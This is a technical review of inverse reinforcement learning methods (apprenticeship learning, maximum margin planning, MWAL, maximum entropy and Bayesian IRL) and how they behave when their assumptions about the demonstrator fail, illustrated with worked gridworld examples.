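# Comparing Inverse Reinforcement Learning Methods When Their Assumptions Fail

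## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what must be assumed

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the IRL problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

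Much of the interest in inferring rewards has been practical, because people can often do a task well without being able to write down the trade-offs they are making. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as its example. A driver balances speed, following distance, pedestrians and a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they doubted that they could weight those aims with confidence. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes later applications, including helicopter manoeuvres, taxi routes and the movements of pedestrians.

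The demonstrator is the agent whose behaviour is observed, whether or not it acts well, and the learner is the person or program that infers the reward. Behaviour alone does not determine a reward, so the learner also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward function produces the demonstrator's behaviour. Misspecification is any difference between what the learner assumes and how the demonstrations were produced.

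### A small gridworld

Most IRL methods describe the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

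A grid of six cells is enough to show how the parts fit together.

| upper left | upper middle | upper right |
|---|---|---|
| start | mud | goal |

At each step the agent moves to a neighbouring cell of its choice, never diagonally. From the goal it passes to an end state and stays there. The reward depends only on the current cell and is 1 at the goal, −0.5 in the mud and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the direct route, which reaches the mud after one step and the goal after two, has a discounted return of 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.36. The detour along the top row reaches the goal after four steps and has a discounted return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so an optimal policy takes the detour.

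The value function Vᵖ(s) of a policy p is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards when the agent follows p. The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At the start cell, Q\* is 0.656 for moving up and 0.36 for moving right.

Many methods also assume that the reward is linear in known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of measurable properties of the state and w a list of weights. The grid has two features, one that equals 1 at the goal and one that equals 1 in the mud, with weights w = (1, −0.5). The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted total of each feature:

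μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ].

They come to (0.81, 0.9) for the direct route and (0.656, 0) for the detour. Because the weights do not change over time, they can move outside the sum, and the value of a policy from the starting distribution becomes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

As Abbeel and Ng pointed out, two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have the same value under every possible w, including the true one, which the learner does not know. The learner can estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations by averaging over recorded trajectories, without knowing any rewards.

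### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of 1 in every state, including the end state, gives every policy in the grid a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Every policy is then optimal, so this reward is consistent with any optimal demonstrator's behaviour, as is a reward of zero everywhere. This problem has been known since the field began and still affects current algorithms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) notes that a linear programme constrained only to fit the demonstrations may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or on how the solver breaks ties. The paper's remedy uses outside knowledge. The learner chooses a baseline policy assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators, then picks the reward that maximises the gap in value between the two.

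Ruling out constants leaves a larger family of alternatives. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory, the γΦ(s′) added at one step cancels the discounted −Φ(s′) added at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential. Every policy's value from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

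Suppose an agent can stay or switch in each of two states, X and Y, and γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends in Y. Let Φ(X) = 0 and Φ(Y) = 10.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 10 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0 |
| Y to X | 0 | −10 |

Under the first column of rewards, the agent appears to like being in Y. Under the second, it appears to like arriving in Y, hate leaving, and be indifferent to the time it spends there. Yet an agent that starts in X earns the same under both: 10 if it goes to Y and stays there, 5.26 if it switches at every step, and 0 if it never leaves X. Observing the agent, for however long, therefore cannot show which description is correct.

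Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as does redistributing reward over next states. For example, if a step leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same expected effect as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of shaping, positive scaling and redistribution turns one into the other. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions for demonstrators that randomise in the maximum entropy manner described below. In that setting, the reward can also take any value in situations the demonstrator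 reaches with probability zero.

This last freedom is a different kind of ambiguity. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) distinguishes reward differences that never change the optimal policy, such as scale and shaping, from those that do change it, perhaps only in states absent from the demonstrations. A learner can ignore the first kind as long as the environment stays fixed, but the second kind can make a machine act very badly the first time it enters an unfamiliar state.

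Economists encountered the shaping problem independently in models of dynamic discrete choice, which infer people's utilities from sequences of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains that they usually address it by assuming the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, such as replacing the engine in a well-known model of bus maintenance. The choice probabilities, the dynamics and the discount factor then determine every other reward. If the anchor's true reward differs from the assumed one, the method returns a shaped version of the true reward.

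### Three models of the demonstrator

The simplest behavioural model is optimality, which assumes that the demonstrator always takes an action with the highest Q\*. This model does not allow for mistakes, and under it demonstrations reveal little about the reward. With the goal's weight set at 1, an optimal demonstrator who takes the detour in the gridworld shows only that the mud's weight is below −0.171, the value at which the two routes are worth the same. Weights of −0.2 and −20 therefore fit the detour equally well.

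Boltzmann rationality allows for error. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b)).

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. In the gridworld, the demonstrator moves up from the start with probability 0.57 when β is 1 and 0.95 when β is 10. Its mistakes are informative because their frequency depends on how much reward they lose. A learner that knows that β is 10 and observes the 0.95 can infer that moving up is worth 0.296 more than moving right, which puts the mud's weight at −0.5. A learner that doesn't know β can't determine the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour.

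The third model, maximum causal entropy, makes randomness part of what the demonstrator pursues. The demonstrator maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ],

where H is the entropy of its choice of action, largest when all actions are equally likely, and α is the weight on it. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in the place of β. In the place of Q\* stands a "soft" action value that counts the entropy still to come:

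Qₛ(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_b exp(Qₛ(s′, b)/α) ].

A Boltzmann demonstrator evaluates each action as if it would behave perfectly from then on, whereas a maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes its own later randomness into account. In the upper right cell of the grid, one step from the goal, the Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 steps onto the goal with probability 0.85. The maximum causal entropy demonstrator with α = 0.1 does so with probability 0.78, because reaching the goal ends the walk and so ends the bonus for varied choices.

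Neither account of the randomness has to be literally true. Kang proves that maximum causal entropy gives the same choice probabilities as an agent who always takes the best option but whose payoffs include private random shocks from a Gumbel distribution. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the demonstrator was making mistakes, experimenting or responding to something the observer could not see.

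Skalse and Abate worked out how much a learner can infer about the reward under each behavioural model when the model is correct and the learner knows the policy exactly. Under Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy, the policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution, which is enough to rank every policy. Under optimality, it determines which policies are optimal but, outside trivial environments, not how the others rank.

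### Assumptions that can fail

Those guarantees hold only if all the learner's assumptions are true. In the classical set-up, as Arora and Doshi describe it, the learner is given the states, actions and transition probabilities in advance, along with an optimal policy or trajectories. We can add the features and the discount factor to this list. The gridworld shows how a mistake in each affects the inferred weight of the mud, whose true value is −0.5 unless stated otherwise.

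The demonstrator may not be rational in the way the learner assumes. If someone who dislikes mud walks straight through it out of habit, a learner that assumes optimality will conclude that the mud's weight is above −0.171. Human behaviour does differ from the standard models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from these models.

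The learner's features may be incomplete. If the top row has a pleasant view but the learner has features only for the mud and the goal, it will attribute the whole detour to the mud.

There may be too few demonstrations to include the demonstrator's rare mistakes. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10 takes the muddy first step about one time in twenty, so in 78 per cent of samples of five walks, every first step is upward. Those first steps are indistinguishable from an optimal demonstrator's, and the sample lacks the information that the mistakes would provide.

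The learner may also assume the wrong dynamics. Suppose that the mud carries no penalty but is sticky, so that only one attempt in four to leave it succeeds. The direct route then has a value of 0.62, and the detour is still the better choice. A learner that assumes every move succeeds will wrongly infer that mud carries a penalty, when the agent took the detour to save time.

The inferred weight also depends on the assumed discount factor. At γ = 0.9 the detour implies a weight below −0.171, while at γ = 0.5, where the delay matters more, it implies one below −0.375. A learner has little basis for choosing γ, since, as Skalse and Abate note, published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

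### Copying a behaviour and learning what someone wants

How much these errors matter depends on what the inferred reward is for. In imitation learning the reward is a means of reproducing the behaviour, whereas in preference elicitation the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants. Abbeel and Ng were concerned with imitation, and stated that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. They guarantee that the learner's policy will perform about as well as the demonstrator's.

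If a robot only has to walk the gridworld as the demonstrator does, inferring a mud weight of −2 instead of −0.5 does no harm, because both weights lead to the detour. The error matters when the robot has to do what the demonstrator would want in a changed gridworld. If the upper middle cell is blocked, the mud route is still worth 0.36 with a weight of −0.5, so the robot should cross the mud. With a weight of −2, the same route is worth −0.99, so the robot will wander near the start for ever.

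Changed circumstances are also where an inferred reward is supposed to be most useful. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the environment can make a policy useless while the goals behind it stay the same. This is true of the demonstrator's actual reward, but not necessarily of the one a learner infers. Skalse and Abate proved that, for any change in the dynamics, however slight, some rewards explain the demonstrations equally well in the old environment but differ as much as two rewards can in the new one. The same holds for a change in the discount factor wherever actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and a particular algorithm may never select such a reward, but the demonstrations don't rule it out.

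## Apprenticeship learning: matching what the demonstrator achieves

The earliest IRL methods treat the demonstrator as optimal, or at least as worth copying. They differ mainly in how they handle the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and used a heuristic to choose one. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng aimed only to imitate the demonstrator. Learning a task from demonstrations this way is called apprenticeship learning.

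### Rewards that make the observed policy optimal

Let P be the matrix of next-state probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, P_a the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The demonstrator's values satisfy v = R + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable next states:

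(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Only R is unknown to the learner, so each line is a linear inequality in the rewards, and a linear programme can search the rewards that satisfy every inequality.

The demonstrator leaves X and then stays in Y, the two states from the shaping example. With γ = 0.9 and a reward that depends only on the current state, its values are v(Y) = 10R(Y) and v(X) = R(X) + 9R(Y). In both states the inequality reduces to R(Y) ≥ R(X), which is all we can infer from the behaviour. Constant rewards still qualify because they make the two sides equal. As *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the inequalities hold strictly only if the observed policy is the unique optimum.

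Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that separates the demonstrator's policy most clearly from the alternatives. Their programme adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one. It maximises this total minus a penalty λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, and keeps every reward within a fixed bound. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains the penalty as a preference for simple rewards that are zero in most states. In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the programme maximises

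2(R(Y) − R(X)) − λ(|R(X)| + |R(Y)|).

For λ below 2 the programme returns R(Y) = 1 and R(X) = −1, and for λ above 2 it returns zero in both states, so too strong a preference for simplicity brings back the degenerate solution. The bound and the penalty determine the sizes of the rewards. In the gridworld, with the goal's weight at 1 and a small λ, the programme lowers the mud's weight to the limit the learner has set, even though the demonstrator acts perfectly and the true weight is −0.5.

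A faulty demonstrator causes a different problem. Suppose that someone in the gridworld steps into the mud, climbs to the top row and follows it to the goal. This roundabout walk has feature expectations of 0.656 for the goal and 0.9 for mud, and under the true weights it is worth 0.206, against 0.656 for the clean detour. No useful pair of weights makes it optimal:

- The direct route crosses the same mud and reaches the goal sooner, so the goal's weight cannot be positive.
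- The detour reaches the goal at the same time without the mud, so the mud's weight cannot be negative.
- If the mud's weight were positive, shuttling between the start and the mud for ever would be better still.
- If the mud's weight were zero and the goal's negative, the walker should avoid the goal.

Only the degenerate zero weights remain. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell themselves listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for further research.

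One fix is to allow violations of the inequalities but penalize them. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soft penalty for cases in which no reward makes the policy optimal. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a slack variable for each state and action to measure how far the corresponding inequality falls short. The learner can then treat some actions as errors, even though the data do not label which ones are.

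The inequalities also depend on the transition probabilities. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) pointed out that no earlier method guaranteed that a reward computed from estimated transition probabilities would make the policy optimal under the true ones. It replaced the linear programme with a version of a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of points. In experiments, the resulting rewards made the policy optimal under the true probabilities more often.

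### Matching feature expectations

For demonstrators observed only through trajectories, Ng and Russell alternated between two steps, finding weights under which the demonstrator outperforms a list of candidate policies and then adding the best policy for those weights to the list. Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but changed its purpose. Their algorithm runs as follows:

1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations μ_E from its trajectories. Choose any policy π₀ and compute μ(π₀).
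2. Find the weights w, of Euclidean length at most 1, that give the demonstrator the largest margin t over every policy found so far, so that w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for each j.
3. If t is at most a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Each policy corresponds to a point in the space of feature expectations, and step 2 finds the direction that best separates the demonstrator's point from the others. This max-margin version needs a quadratic programming solver because the length of w is limited.

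The projection version needs no such solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, which starts at μ(π₀), and sets w = μ_E − μ̄. After each planning step, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations. It uses the remaining distance between μ̄ and μ_E as t.

Two iterations are enough in the gridworld. The demonstrator takes the detour, so μ_E = (0.656, 0) for goal and mud. The learner starts with the direct route.

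| Iteration | Running point μ̄ | Weights w (goal, mud) | Distance t | Best policy for w | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.81, 0.9) | (−0.154, −0.9) | 0.913 | Wander near the start | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.294, 0.326) | (0.362, −0.326) | 0.488 | Detour | (0.656, 0) |

The first weights penalise the goal, because the direct route reaches it sooner than the demonstrator does and so collects more of the discounted goal feature. The best policy under these weights wanders and never goes to the goal. On the line between the direct route and wandering, the point closest to μ_E is 64 per cent of the way along. This point gives the second set of weights, which reward the goal and penalise mud, so the planner returns the detour. The running point then moves to μ_E, and the algorithm stops because the distance is zero.

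The max-margin version finds weights in the same two directions. The versions can differ once there are more policies, because max-margin searches for the closest point among all mixtures of the policies found so far, while projection searches only along the latest line. Abbeel and Ng found that projection converged slightly faster on 128 by 128 grids with 64 features, averaged over 40 runs.

### What the match guarantees

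Abbeel and Ng assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1. Dividing the gridworld's weights by 1.5 meets this condition without changing any preference. Suppose that the learner has a policy π whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's. For any admissible w, the difference in value is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1 × ε.

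The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of a vector never exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1 for the true weights. The bound therefore holds for the true weights, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal.

The proof doesn't use the weights that the algorithm finds, so the guarantee holds even when they are wrong. In the worked example, the final weights put the mud at −0.9 relative to the goal, while the true value is −0.5. The learner still copies the detour perfectly. But if the upper middle cell is blocked, the robot should cross the mud, and that route is worth exactly zero under the inferred weights. A robot that plans with these weights has no reason to prefer reaching the goal to wandering near the start.

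For each admissible w, the algorithm's final list contains at least one policy that earns within ε of the demonstrator, but the right policy cannot be identified because the true w is unknown. Abbeel and Ng suggest having a person inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the learner can compute the mixture of policies closest to μ_E and draw one policy from it at the start of each run. A mixture of at most k + 1 policies is enough, where k is the number of features.

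Both versions stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations. The proof shows that the distance begins no larger than √k/(1 − γ) and that each iteration multiplies it by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)) until it falls to ε. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this works out at about 198,000 iterations, so the bound rules out endless running but says little about typical speed. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiments for 30. They also bound the extra loss from estimating μ_E from samples and from rewards that lie partly outside the features.

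The guarantee limits how much better than the demonstrator the learner can do as tightly as it limits how much worse. A learner that exactly matches the roundabout walker's feature expectations also earns 0.206, but it may walk differently. One mixture of policies with the same feature expectations takes the direct route on 81 per cent of runs, wanders near the start for ever on 15 per cent, and shuttles between the start and the mud for ever on 4 per cent. It therefore fails to reach the goal on 19 per cent of runs, while the demonstrator always reaches it.

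Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them. The learned policies reproduced every style recognisably. For the nasty driver, the collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 under the learned policy, and its inferred weight was positive. That weight is correct if the driver wanted to hit cars, but a driver who was trying to avoid them and failing would have produced the same policy if the feature expectations were the same. Because the experiment had no true reward, Abbeel and Ng could judge the results only by how the driving looked and how closely the features matched.

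### Maximum margin planning

Matching every feature is demanding because it makes the learner nearly as good as the demonstrator under all linear rewards at once. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) aimed instead for weights that would make a robot's route planner choose paths like a teacher's, including on maps where the teacher had given no demonstrations. They took no position on whether the teacher was maximising a reward.

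Each training example i consists of a map and the teacher's path yᵢ through it. Let f(y) be the total of each feature along a path y, and let L(y, yᵢ) be a loss that measures how far y departs from the teacher's path, for instance by counting the cells that y visits and the teacher did not. The method seeks small weights w and small slacks ζᵢ that satisfy

w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [ w·f(y) + L(y, yᵢ) ].

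The teacher's path must therefore score higher than each alternative by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths. Zero weights provide no margin, so the slack would have to cover the whole loss of the most different path. The zero reward thus incurs a large penalty, whereas it satisfies the plain optimality constraints without any slack.

To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adds the loss to the current reward and plans the best path, then raises the weights on features that the teacher's path has more of and lowers them on features that the planned path has more of. Any fast planner can find the path. If some weights fit every example with the full margin, the total loss over n successive maps grows only about as fast as √(n log n), so the average loss per map falls towards zero.

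Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on satellite images with two kinds of example path, one that followed the road and one that used trees for cover. The method learned costs from a single example of each kind, and these costs produced the same kind of path in a region outside the training data. On laser data from a helicopter, the method also planned better than a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. The classifier predicted 70 to 85 per cent of moves correctly, but its complete paths matched the teacher's poorly.

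These tests used teachers who did what they intended. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list suboptimal demonstrators as a weakness of the method, and the gridworld shows why. The roundabout walk and the clean detour differ only in the 0.9 of mud, so the constraint between them is

0.9 w_mud + ζ ≥ L.

The learner must either accept a slack penalty or infer that the walker likes mud. Slack can absorb a few bad demonstrations among many good ones, but a fault that recurs in most demonstrations will change the weights.

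### Playing against the worst-case reward

None of these methods uses the fact that people often know which features are good and which are bad, even when they cannot say how much each one matters. In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, built this knowledge into the problem. They define each feature so that more of it is better, replacing mud with its negative, for example, and require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1. The learner then chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make ψ look worst relative to the demonstrator:

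v\* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ].

This is a zero-sum game, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem its value v\* is the same whichever side moves first. If the opponent fixes the weights first, the learner can respond with an optimal policy, which earns at least as much as the demonstrator, so v\* is never negative. It is positive when some mixture beats the demonstrator on every feature.

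Their algorithm, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), starts with equal feature weights and plans an optimal policy for them. It then compares the policy with the demonstrator on each feature and reduces the weights, most for the features where the policy is furthest ahead. After many rounds of planning and reweighting, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it has computed. With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is at least the demonstrator's value plus v\* − ε with high probability.

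The number of iterations grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. With k = 64 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the two bounds are roughly 1.7 million and 8.6 million iterations.

MWAL improves on the roundabout walker. Compared with that walk, the direct route gains 0.154 on the goal and nothing on mud, while the detour gains 0.9 on mud and nothing on the goal. The safest mixture takes the direct route 85 per cent of the time and the detour 15 per cent, which gains 0.131 on both features. Under the true weights of 1 for the goal and −0.5 for mud, the mixture earns 0.403, about twice the walker's 0.206 but well short of the detour's 0.656. It earns less than the detour because MWAL also guards against weights other than the true ones.

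MWAL also fails to correct some faults. For example, someone who dislikes mud may walk straight through it out of habit. Every other route takes longer to reach the goal, so the opponent can put all the weight on the goal. The value of the game is then zero, and MWAL copies the direct route. MWAL can correct a demonstrator who does worse on some features without gaining on others, but it can't distinguish a fault that trades one feature for another from a preference.

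Syed and Schapire tested MWAL against the projection algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, and the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and drive off the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
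| Projection, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm reproduced both drivers' faults exactly. MWAL removed the bad driver's faults completely, but it did the same with no demonstrator, so the improvement came from the signs of the features. It kept the fast driver's speed, since speed might be all that matters, and still collided about once every two seconds. Syed and Schapire advise including both a feature and its negative when the learner is unsure of the feature's sign. If the learner does this for every feature, the value of the game is zero and MWAL imitates the demonstrator, as the projection algorithm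 does.

Even the guarantee of doing no worse than the demonstrator depends on correctly predicting what each policy would achieve. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two small driving problems in which the learner knows that keeping a safe distance is good. In the first, the right action is always the same, and the demonstrator takes it 90 per cent of the time. The game-theoretic learner takes it every time and gets more reward. In the second, the right action depends on whether the car in front is slowing down, which the demonstrator can see but the learner cannot. The demonstrator always responds correctly, so both actions always turn out well in the recorded data. The learner concludes that either will do, picks one, and gets half the demonstrator's reward. Bareinboim and colleagues address this by first restricting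 the learner to policies whose effects it can work out from the data and a diagram of what causes what, then having it play the same game.

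## Maximum entropy and Bayesian methods

The apprenticeship methods either copy a demonstrator's mistakes or correct them with outside knowledge of which features are good, but none of them models how the mistakes arise. Bayesian IRL (2007) and maximum entropy IRL (2008) do this by giving every course of behaviour a probability under every reward function, so a poor choice is treated as unlikely instead of impossible.

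### Maximum entropy over trajectories

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's features, but applied it to a probability distribution over whole trajectories. If f(ζ) is the total of each feature along trajectory ζ, and f̃ is the average of these totals over the demonstrations, the distribution P must satisfy

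Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃.

Many distributions over trajectories satisfy the feature-matching constraint. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which spreads probability as evenly as the constraint allows. It therefore favours one trajectory over another only on the basis of their features.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier w to each feature's constraint and set the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero. This gives log P(ζ) = w·f(ζ) + constant, or

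P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers can now serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e.

The same weights maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is the demonstrated features minus the expected ones:

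∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) f(ζ).

If the model crosses mud more often than the demonstrator does, the mud's weight falls. When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so following the gradient leads to the best fit.

Suppose that the gridworld allows only three routes and the learner watches 20 walks.

| Route | Goal feature | Mud feature | Walks |
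|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.656 | 0 | 16 |
| Direct | 0.81 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Roundabout | 0.656 | 0.9 | 1 |

The demonstrated averages are 0.679 for the goal and 0.18 for mud. With both weights at zero, the three routes are equally probable and the expected features are 0.707 and 0.6, so the gradient is (−0.028, −0.42). The first step therefore lowers the mud's weight sharply and the goal's weight slightly, but later steps raise the goal's weight. At the best fit, the direct route is three times as probable as the roundabout one and differs from it only in the goal feature, so 0.154 w_goal = ln 3. The third route is 16 times as probable as the roundabout one and differs from it only in the mud feature, so 0.9 w_mud = −ln 16. The weights are 7.14 for the goal and −3.08 for mud, a mud-to-goal ratio of −0.43.

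Here a single roundabout walk helps to determine both weights, even though no useful reward made that walk optimal. The method can use the walk because it is rare. If the walker had gone that way every time, the fit would have raised the mud's weight and lowered the goal's without limit.

Real environments have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues sum over them recursively. They work backwards from the final states to get the action probabilities, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

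Their model also makes routes with equal reward equally likely, which Boltzmann rationality does not always do. Ziebart and colleagues describe three routes from A to B with equal reward, two of which share their first stretch of road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses between two equally good first actions, so it takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

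To compare the models, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described roads and turns with 22 features, fitted each model on a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips. The most likely route under maximum entropy matched 78.8 per cent of the distance actually driven, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann model, 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning and 72.4 per cent for a model based on expected travel times. These scores measure how well each model predicts routes, but not whether the inferred rewards were the drivers' own.

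### Random outcomes and causal entropy

When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues approximate the distribution by multiplying exp(w·f(ζ)) by the probabilities of the transitions along ζ. They justify this by assuming the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Otherwise, the approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble's weight is 0.5e³ + 0.5e⁻¹⁰, or about 10.0, and the safe action's is e, or about 2.7. The formula therefore predicts that the agent will gamble 79 per cent of the time, although the gamble is worth −3.5 on average.

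*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a risk-seeking bias. As Gleave and Toyer show, the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the environment's transitions. Maximising the sum favours actions with uncertain results. The causal version, which Ziebart introduced in 2010, maximises only the first part:

H(π) = E[ −Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

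"Causal" means that each action can depend on the states so far but not on later ones, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains in extending the method to large populations of interacting agents. The resulting demonstrator uses the soft action values described earlier, which average over outcomes before taking the exponential, and it gambles about 1 per cent of the time.

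To fit the causal model, the learner repeatedly computes the soft action values and the resulting policy for the current weights, then moves the weights by a small multiple of the demonstrated features minus that policy's expected features. The causal and original versions are equivalent when outcomes are certain.

The demonstrator's reliability is fixed by assumption before the reward is fitted. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* analyses the case of several demonstrators who share one reward. It sets each demonstrator's inverse temperature from a declared level of suboptimality, then fits only the reward. If a declared level is wrong, only the reward can adjust to make up the difference.

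The likelihood view also allows the reward to be a neural network, with the gradient of the network's output replacing the features. Gleave and Toyer note that this loses the feature-matching justification, although it seems to work well in practice. They describe three methods that take this approach. Maximum Entropy Deep IRL learned rewards in gridworlds from pixels, Guided Cost Learning estimates the sum over trajectories from samples, and Adversarial IRL trains a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the learner's own behaviour. The last two work on simulated robots with continuous movements, but they approximate the original version of maximum entropy IRL, which is exact only when outcomes are certain. Maximum entropy remains a common starting point. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it instead of margin-based, Bayesian or adversarial frameworks because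 it allows for suboptimal demonstrators.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum entropy IRL returns one reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) proposed computing a probability distribution over reward functions, because demonstrations usually fit more than one.

The prior P(R) is a distribution over reward functions, set before the learner observes any behaviour. A uniform prior over a bounded range represents ignorance about the reward. A Laplacian prior suits problems in which most states have negligible rewards, and a beta prior suits those with a few goals among many low-reward states.

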